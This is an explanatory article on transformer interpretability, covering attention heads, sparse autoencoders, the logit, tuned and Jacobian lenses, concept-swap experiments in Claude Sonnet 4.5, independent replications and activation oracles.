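# Reading what a neural network attends to from its internal features, and what its changes of focus show

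## What attention, features and focus mean in a transformer

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often ask which people, objects and ideas a model represents at a given point in a text, and why. In everyday speech, people ask what the model is "paying attention to". This wording is confusing because attention is also the name of a particular calculation inside these networks, and knowing its result may not be enough to tell which ideas the model is representing.

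### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A separate program first cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word breaks into several; the English-to-German system of 2017 had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors had 512 numbers in the 2017 model and have up to tens of thousands in large recent ones. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the text. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on vectors, one for each token position.

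A transformer computes in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 of them. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from some positions to others. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

Most interpretability researchers now describe how these parts connect in the way that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. Heads and MLPs read the vector at a position, compute something from it, and add the result back rather than replacing the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, does no processing of its own. It is a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts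 the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token.

A vector that starts out representing a single token picks up information from its context as it passes through the layers. The token "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". The two vectors become different when attention heads copy information from the preceding word.

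### An attention head, worked by hand

At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information to look for, the key represents what a query can match at that position, and the value is what the head copies if the match succeeds. To compare two positions, the head takes the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each vector, to get the attention score.

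Dividing the scores by √*d* is a precaution against large scores. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, the number of entries in each vector, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave almost no signal for training the model. Their heads had *d* = 64, so they divided by 8.

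A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight on position j = exp(score j) / (sum of exp(score) over all available positions)

Suppose the text so far is "Priya thanked Daniel", and a head at "Daniel" has a score of 3 for "Priya", 1 for "thanked" and 0 for "Daniel" itself. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head mixes the three value vectors in those proportions, passes the mixture through one last matrix, and adds the outcome to the residual stream at "Daniel". For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the weights and the mixture come out of a single formula:

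Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In a model that writes text from left to right, a head must not draw on later tokens. Designers prevent this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

The weights share a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others. If the score of "thanked" rises from 1 to 3, the weights become 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The weight on "Priya" drops by more than a third, although neither the key at "Priya" nor the query at "Daniel" has changed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, a method it calls QK attribution, and lists this dependence between positions as a limitation. Explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it attended so little to the others.

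Each layer runs many heads in parallel, eight in the 2017 model, and every head has its own matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head does two separable jobs. The query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, and the value and output matrices, together called the OV circuit, determine what it writes after attending to them. The head in the example could put the same weight of 0.84 on "Priya" whether it copied her name, only the fact that the name is a woman's, or next to nothing.

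### Features and superposition

The vectors in a transformer are hard to read because a single number in them seldom corresponds to a single idea. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the vector space that stand for a recognisable property or concept. The further a vector extends along the direction, the more active the feature. In the classic illustration, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

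In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, such as more than 512 features in a space of 512 dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to pass a set of artificial features through a narrow layer and then recover them. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. They then added one nonlinear step at the output, which sets negative numbers to zero. This second network behaved like the first when the features were active all the time, but as the features became rarer, it began to store more than five, along directions that were no longer at right angles to one another.

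Features can share dimensions as long as they are rarely active together. For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions, A to E, are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only A is active, at strength 1, then measuring the vector along each direction gives 1 for A, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves only A. But if A and C are both active at strength 1, they each measure 0.19, while B, which lies between them and is inactive, measures 0.62. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors warn that it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks carries over to real ones, though superposition has become the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things.

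If a model does store features this way, one needs a method to unmix them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the vector from the model, b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and each f is how active that feature is. The first half of the SAE computes the activities by subtracting an offset from x, multiplying by a learned matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. The second half multiplies each direction by its activity and adds up the results. Training penalises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and also the total of the activities. The second penalty drives most of the activities to zero on any given input, so a handful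 of features has to account for the vector.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and tried dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features. They decomposed the activity inside the MLP, but noted that the same procedure would work on the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues later did this with an SAE for the residual stream at each layer of a much larger model. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the features an SAE finds, but its output has a useful format, a short list of concepts with a strength beside each.

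### Attention and focus

A model's "attention" can mean two different things. In the technical sense, it is the weights that a particular head, at a particular position, gives to other positions. The word can also refer to focus, meaning the concepts that a readout such as an SAE finds strongly active in the residual stream at a given position and layer, regardless of how they got there.

Attention weights and focus can differ even in an ordinary sentence. In "Priya thanked Daniel because he had covered her shift", suppose a head at the token "shift" puts nearly all its weight on "he". A heatmap, the usual picture of attention weights, would show a bright cell at "he" and a dark one at "Daniel". But if a head in an earlier layer has already copied information about Daniel to the position of "he", the later head brings that information to "shift". Daniel is then in focus at "shift", even though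 that head put almost no weight on his name.

A head can also attend strongly to a token while copying little specific information from it. At "her", a head might put a weight of 0.9 on "Priya" while its OV circuit copies only grammatical gender and number. A heatmap would highlight "Priya", although the head had moved almost nothing specific to her. The strongest features at "her" might well concern Daniel and the favour he did. This example is invented, but it doesn't require an unusual model. It is possible because where a head attends is separate from what it writes, and because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers put there.

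Attention weights relate pairs of positions, while focus belongs to one position at one layer. Each head has its own set of weights, so the encoder of the 2017 transformer, the half that processes the source sentence, produces 48 heatmaps for one sentence from its 6 layers of 8 heads. To work out the focus from these heatmaps, a researcher has to know what each head copied and what was already in the residual stream.

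### The 2019 debate on attention weights

Before SAEs existed, researchers used heatmaps of attention weights as explanations. If a model called a film review negative and the weights were highest on "waste", they might conclude that "waste" had led to that prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word and carries a summary, the hidden state, from each word to the next. The networks were BiLSTMs, which process the text in both directions. A single attention layer weighted the hidden states, added them up and passed the sum to the output. The ten datasets included film reviews, news articles, hospital records and questions about short stories.

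"Attention is not Explanation" first tests whether attention weights rank the words of a text in the same order as two more direct measures of importance. One is how much the output changes when a word is deleted, and the other is the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word. Agreement between rankings is measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On a task of distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, τ between attention and gradients was lower, at about 0.1. The two direct measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

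In another test, Jain and Wallace changed a trained model's attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. For one negative review, the model's output was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative, and the largest weight was on "waste". They found a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that review's output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights almost as different from the originals as is mathematically possible that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). One exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. When the patient did have diabetes, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because a few words carry the evidence.

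Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the ranking results but disputed the test with altered weights. They argued that a trained model's attention weights come from parameters that developed together with the rest of the model, and that Jain and Wallace had removed this connection. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so a search could adjust 179 weights to produce a single output and would very likely succeed.

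Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the model needed its attention layer. Forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news tasks. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, finding other weights that also work proves little. As they write, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary when no one is deliberately trying to change them. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences but already varied a good deal on records of patients without diabetes, so the differences that Jain and Wallace found on those records are less impressive.

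They argued that a fairer adversary would be a whole model trained to give the same outputs as the original with different attention weights on every text. They trained one that matched the original's F1 score of 0.906 on IMDb, while its attention weights were on average more than halfway to the maximum possible difference from the original's. Jain and Wallace's basic concern therefore still holds, although the text-by-text search had exaggerated it considerably.

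In their last and most informative experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from each model and imposed them on a much simpler one that processes each word in isolation. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this simpler model too. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
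|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. They matched the original weights only on anaemia, where a few indicative words again leave an adversary little room to change the weights.

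These results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Learned attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but different weights can produce the same prediction. Whether the weights count as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible account of a decision, which a person would find sensible, from a faithful one, which describes what actually produced it. Heatmaps can still provide a plausible account. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that anyone seeking the one faithful account has reason for pause. Neither team asked which concepts were active inside the model, so even if attention weights fully explained its predictions, the question of focus would remain open.

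The findings also don't necessarily transfer to transformers, which have many layers of attention heads, whereas these networks had a single attention layer just before the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments, with little theory. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) have since argued that the formal arguments against attention weights are mistaken. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it plays a causal role in predictions on tasks that depend on context. Their claim is narrower than the one behind the heatmaps because it concerns a processed version of the weights.

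### Two further problems in transformers

The first problem comes from the softmax. It makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. When no position matches well, many language models put much of the weight on the first token of the text, largely regardless of what it is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

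A sink looks important in a heatmap but may contribute very little. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on "Priya", whose value vector has length 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the mixture, and "Priya" contributes one of length 0.5. Most of what the head copied came from "Priya", which the heatmap shows as nearly dark. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists several proposed fixes for raw attention weights, including one from Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) that takes the size of the transformed vectors into account. This helps with sinks but does not show what the copied vector means.

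The other problem is that a position deep in the network no longer represents only its own word. Jain and Wallace suspected this in their recurrent models, where the hidden state at a word can depend on every word in the text, but the heatmap assigns the weight to that one word. In support, they found that the agreement between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 in a simpler model without this mixing. Transformers mix information between positions at every layer. Elhage and colleagues preferred the name "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because they believe the vector at a position often has space set aside for information about other tokens.

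Kamath and colleagues describe an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The text mentions a fondness for visiting Aunt Sally, and a little later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the heads responsible attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues remark that this explains very little without knowing why the heads attended there. Part of the reason is that other heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active. The later heads matched on those features as well as on the fact that "Sally" is a name. The attention score adds all of this into one number, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that this conceals how the two tokens interact.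 A heatmap of those heads would have one bright cell, at "Sally", and would not show that the first "Aunt" contributed.

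## Reading which concepts are active inside a model

Kamath and colleagues found that features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active at "Sally" by decomposing the vector there with an SAE. An SAE is one of several readouts, which are methods that turn a vector from inside a model into something a person can understand. Each readout detects only some concepts, so any claim about a model's focus depends on the readout used.

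### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one concept, which the researcher picks beforehand. To find out whether a model represents that a text is in Spanish, for instance, one can collect residual stream vectors from a few thousand texts, label each vector as Spanish or not, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out near 1 for the Spanish vectors h and near 0 for the others. For a new vector, the probe gives a single number, the estimated probability that the text is Spanish.

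Probes take little compute, but a probe for Spanish detects only one concept, and that concept may not be Spanish. If most of the Spanish texts in the collection were about football, the probe may have learned to detect football instead. An accurate probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, which means changing the vector and checking whether the output changes.

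### Features from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE needs no labels and can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Its features start out unnamed, and a researcher or a language model names each one after looking at the texts that activate it most. If the name is wrong, the readout is wrong too, even if the feature is good.

A bigger difficulty is that the same vector can seem to contain one concept or several, depending on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Bricken and colleagues found that features split as the dictionary grows. With 512 features, their SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, it had three, one of them mostly for digits and another mostly for letters.

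In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) report a more harmful effect, in which features that seemed to mark words beginning with a certain letter stayed inactive on some of those words. The penalty on total activity can cause this. Suppose one direction stands for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "snake". The model's vector at "snake" is the sum of the two, each at strength 1. Separate features for the two directions give a total activity of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between them produces the same vector at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "snake" feature that has absorbed the initial letter, and the general feature for S stays at zero on that word. Someone who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter.

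Different training runs also produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and varied only the random starting values. SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. A feature found in only one run may still capture a real regularity, because there can be several good ways to divide up the same vectors. But this result makes it hard to argue that any single SAE has found the model's own list of concepts.

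Every SAE's reconstruction misses part of the original vector. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's own vectors with the reconstructions, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So if a concept is missing from an SAE's features, that is only weak evidence that it is missing from the model.

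### The logit lens

The last step of a language model already converts a vector into words. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed applying that step early, to the vector h at an intermediate layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model performs just before its output, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, and the method needs no training.

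*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The prompt does not name the spider, so the model has to identify it to continue with the number of legs. At lower layers, the logit lens lists continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

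The logit lens works only to the extent that a concept has the same direction at an intermediate layer as at the output. This is roughly true in late layers and much less so in early ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the readouts are biased toward certain tokens and that the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens is an attempt to fix this by adding a separate map for each layer, which researchers train to predict the model's final output. It can predict that output so well that it obscures the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and the Mars step was hard to see.

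### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens (J-lens) at Anthropic. It is based on how a very small change in the vector at layer ℓ and position t would change the final vectors at that position and later ones. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t describes this effect at position t′. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector at t′ per unit of change in the j-th number of the vector at layer ℓ. Software can compute the matrix for any prompt with the procedure that computes gradients during training.

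A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a direction's general effect with its effect in that context. Suppose that in a prompt about spiders' legs, a nudge along some direction raises the score of "eight" by 2 and the score of "spider" by 0.5. From this prompt alone, the direction seems to stand for "eight". Now suppose that in a hundred other prompts the same nudge doesn't affect "eight" but still raises "spider" by about 0.5 at some later point. Over all 101 prompts, the average effect is 0.02 on "eight" and 0.5 on "spider". Averaging keeps the direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider" and almost removes its effect on counting legs.

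The J-lens therefore uses an average over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The corpus consists of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one square matrix for each layer, which researchers compute once and then reuse. The readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

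so J_ℓ takes the place of all the layers that remain. The output is again a ranking of the vocabulary, and it is identical to the logit lens if J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ that on average disposes the model to say one particular token.

On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar. By layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" have replaced it.

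The J-lens benefits a good deal from including later positions. Versions that count only the effect on the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves basketball at the token "Jordan", before the text mentions a sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point but could plausibly come later.

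For those tests, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 must work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for questions with an intermediate fact, such as the one about Mars, and large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate fact disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction. The J-lens needed as few as 10 prompts to beat both other lenses.

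Its readouts are most useful between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, where they often name something the text leaves unsaid, such as a bug in code or the function of a protein given only as a raw sequence. In roughly the first third of the model they are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they just show the next token. Even in the middle range, some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. Part of the noise may come from averaging over very different contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* proposes sorting the vectors at each layer into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately for each.

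### The J-space and its share of the vector

A ranking of the vocabulary has no natural cut-off, and words near the top are often close to synonymous. To get a definite list of active concepts, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the vector as a sum of a few J-lens vectors:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with no c below zero

The limit on k is essential because the vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can add up to almost any vector in many different ways. For example, in a plane, the unit vector at 60 degrees is the sum of the unit vectors at 0 and 120 degrees. If each of the three stands for a concept, a vector pointing along 60 degrees could contain one concept or two. Preferring shorter lists resolves the ambiguity in favour of one.

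The J-space is the set of vectors that such sums can produce with k terms, where k is usually at most 25. A search procedure looks for the sum closest to h. That sum is the J-space component of h, and subtracting it from h gives the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues arrived at the figure of 25 by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. The figure is the approximate median for the middle layers. Several vectors can relate to the same idea, so 25 vectors do not represent 25 separate ideas. For example, after Sonnet 4.5 had read just the word "shark" in a list, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

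The J-space component accounts for a small part of the vector. At the layers Gurnee and colleagues measured, it never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Variance measures size, so this does not mean that the J-space contains a tenth of the model's information. They also found that only a small fraction of SAE features aligned with the J-space. The others mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

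### Swapping concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

If these directions make the model more likely to say certain words, swapping them should change what it says. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. In one trial, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the vector's component along the "Soccer" direction with one of equal size along the "Rugby" direction, at every position, and the model answered "Rugby".

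This is partly true by construction, since a J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes a word more likely. For a stricter test, the team computed a concept vector without using the lens. They recorded the residual stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space component, this time with k = 16, and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance, so they rescaled all the changes to the same size before repeating the swap. They counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers, using only items that were not in the top ten before the swap.

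| Vectors used for the swap | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. The remainder had no effect when the team held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in all layers, which kept the concept from re-entering the J-space before the output.

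To name a concept, the model therefore relies almost entirely on a small part of the concept's representation. The other 93% or so may still matter for tasks that do not involve naming. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can choose a next word in the correct tense even when the word "past" never appears in the readout, so the J-lens can miss a property that the model is using. In some cases, swaps along J-lens vectors can also change the result of a reasoning step, such as the number of legs an animal has.

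### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic asked Nanda to review the work before publication, and he tried to reproduce it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They fitted the lens on 25 sequences of 128 tokens. The tests with multilingual prompts and misspelt words succeeded, and swapping items in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks the weaker model or mistakes by his team could explain these failures.

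The replication does not independently confirm the original result for questions with an intermediate fact. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate fact is France and the answer is Paris. In the middle layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate fact changed the output more effectively than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model first identifies the country. On Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well. Nanda suspects, plausibly, that his questions were too easy and that the directions for "France" and "Paris" were too closely related to separate the two steps.

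Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that the J-lens finds intermediate concepts and does so better than the logit lens. He expects it to produce many false positives and would like data on how many. For now, he recommends using it to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and then checking them with other methods.

An independent experimenter got a clearly negative result on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The experimenter tested whether a lens could recover the model's own most likely next token from earlier layers. The logit lens did best at all 11 layers tested on the smallest version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 on a larger one (355 million).

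The J-lens probably didn't lose because the first fit used only 30 sequences, since a new fit on 150 changed very little and 10 had been enough on Sonnet 4.5. The choice of test matters more. The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a good sign, because a lens for unspoken concepts should not just anticipate the output. The experimenter never checked for unspoken concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. It is harder to explain why the J-lens did worse on the next several tokens as well, since it counts effects on later positions and should have had an advantage there. The lens should be tested on a small or old model before being relied on there.

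Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted J-lenses to 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared how each model arranges the J-lens vectors of the same 1,456 words, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from rotation and size. The average similarity between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Most of this similarity comes from the unembedding matrices, which give 0.64 on their own, but the Jacobians clearly add to it.

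They then moved vectors from one model to another. They took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the coordinates of Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. Adding it to the part of the vision system that processed a photo of a dog changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant". This is good evidence that J-lens vectors capture something that different models share and use. The experiment does not measure how often a word in a ranked readout is wrong, which Nanda wanted to know.

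### Concepts that need more than one token

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. In Sonnet 4.5, "blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" (an instruction that an attacker hides in a text) shows up as two separate words, so a person reading the list has to recognise the fragments. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language models that give in to a majority, searches for a named entity by the first token of each main word in its name. This works for distinctive names but less well when many names begin the same way.

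Which concepts the lens can find also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, and Nanda and his colleagues noticed that tokens for "what does it mean" became prominent after puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. When they steered the model away from those tokens, it recognised puns and wordplay less often. They call these results preliminary. If models with English vocabularies have a similar concept, no single token would reveal it.

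Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The word's direction is the one that best separates the model's vectors at the ends of those passages from its vectors at the ends of passages for other words. On 126 questions whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the template lens worked about equally well at every length, while the J-lens did much worse on longer concepts. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes lists the final answer too early. Someone also has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance.

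Even with a larger vocabulary, a readout would still be a list of separate words. For "Priya thanked Daniel", it might contain "Priya", "Daniel" and "grateful" without showing who was grateful to whom.

### Models that describe activations in words

Several recent methods produce sentences, which can express such relations. One method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. The oracle is usually a lightly retrained copy of the model under study, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). The researcher inserts the vectors at reserved places in the oracle's prompt and adds a question in ordinary language, and the oracle writes an answer.

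*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the accuracy of an oracle that reads activation vectors from Qwen2.5-7B. On types of question it was not trained on, where guessing would be right half the time, the oracle was right 92.5% of the time about the language of a text, 85.3% about the topic of a news story and 84.1% about whether something was singular or plural. These scores show that the oracle reads the vectors, but it still got about one in six of the singular-or-plural questions wrong. The questions were also easy and had known answers, whereas an auditor would more likely ask an open question about something nobody can check.

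The fluency of an oracle's answer does not show how likely it is to be correct. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating the chance that an answer is correct, using four oracles. The oracles had to recover a secret word that a model had learned in training but did not write in its outputs. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, given some examples with known answers, rescaling the oracle's own probability worked as well as asking it twenty times. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that, after further training, can fail to report particular concepts even when those concepts are present in the vector.

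*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no questions or labels. One language model turns a vector into a description, a second turns the description back into a vector, and the two are trained together so that the result resembles the original. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an independent version for a Qwen model that recovered 70% of the variance, far more than the J-space component does. Even when this figure is high, a description can be false, because joint training can lead the first model to include a false statement that the second has learned to use as a code. Gurnee and colleagues consider this risk of confabulation a disadvantage compared with the J-lens.

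*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* shows how misleading the descriptions can be. It applies the method to fine-tuned versions of a model, each with one correct word that the description should mention. For Qwen2.5-7B, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for which another word was correct. This count is generous because it includes any case where at least one of four attempts mentioned the word. Even so, an auditor who saw "book" in one of these descriptions would have learned very little about the model.

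## What moves a model's focus from one concept to another

A readout such as the J-lens can show what is in focus at a position but not why. To look for causes, researchers can change one thing about the prompt or the model and compare the readouts. Most of these experiments come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues varied the instructions, the question, the preceding text, the clarity of the input and the model's training. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

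### Instructions to think about a concept or ignore it

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at "ook", the middle token of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes came close behind. The readouts also contained words for the mental task, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, they switched to "edly", the next token. The model output only the sentence about the painting.

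When the model was told to evaluate 3² − 2, the readout at the same token went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then, at later layers, to "seven". So focus can change within a single position, here in the order of the calculation. Counting was harder. When the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, the readout after a 40-character line contained "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty".

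The concept almost never appeared in the readouts when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the prompt told the model to think about it, and larger models tended to do better. An instruction to ignore the concept, such as "X is irrelevant to this task", produced a rate between these two. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to people who try not to think about a white bear and end up thinking about one.

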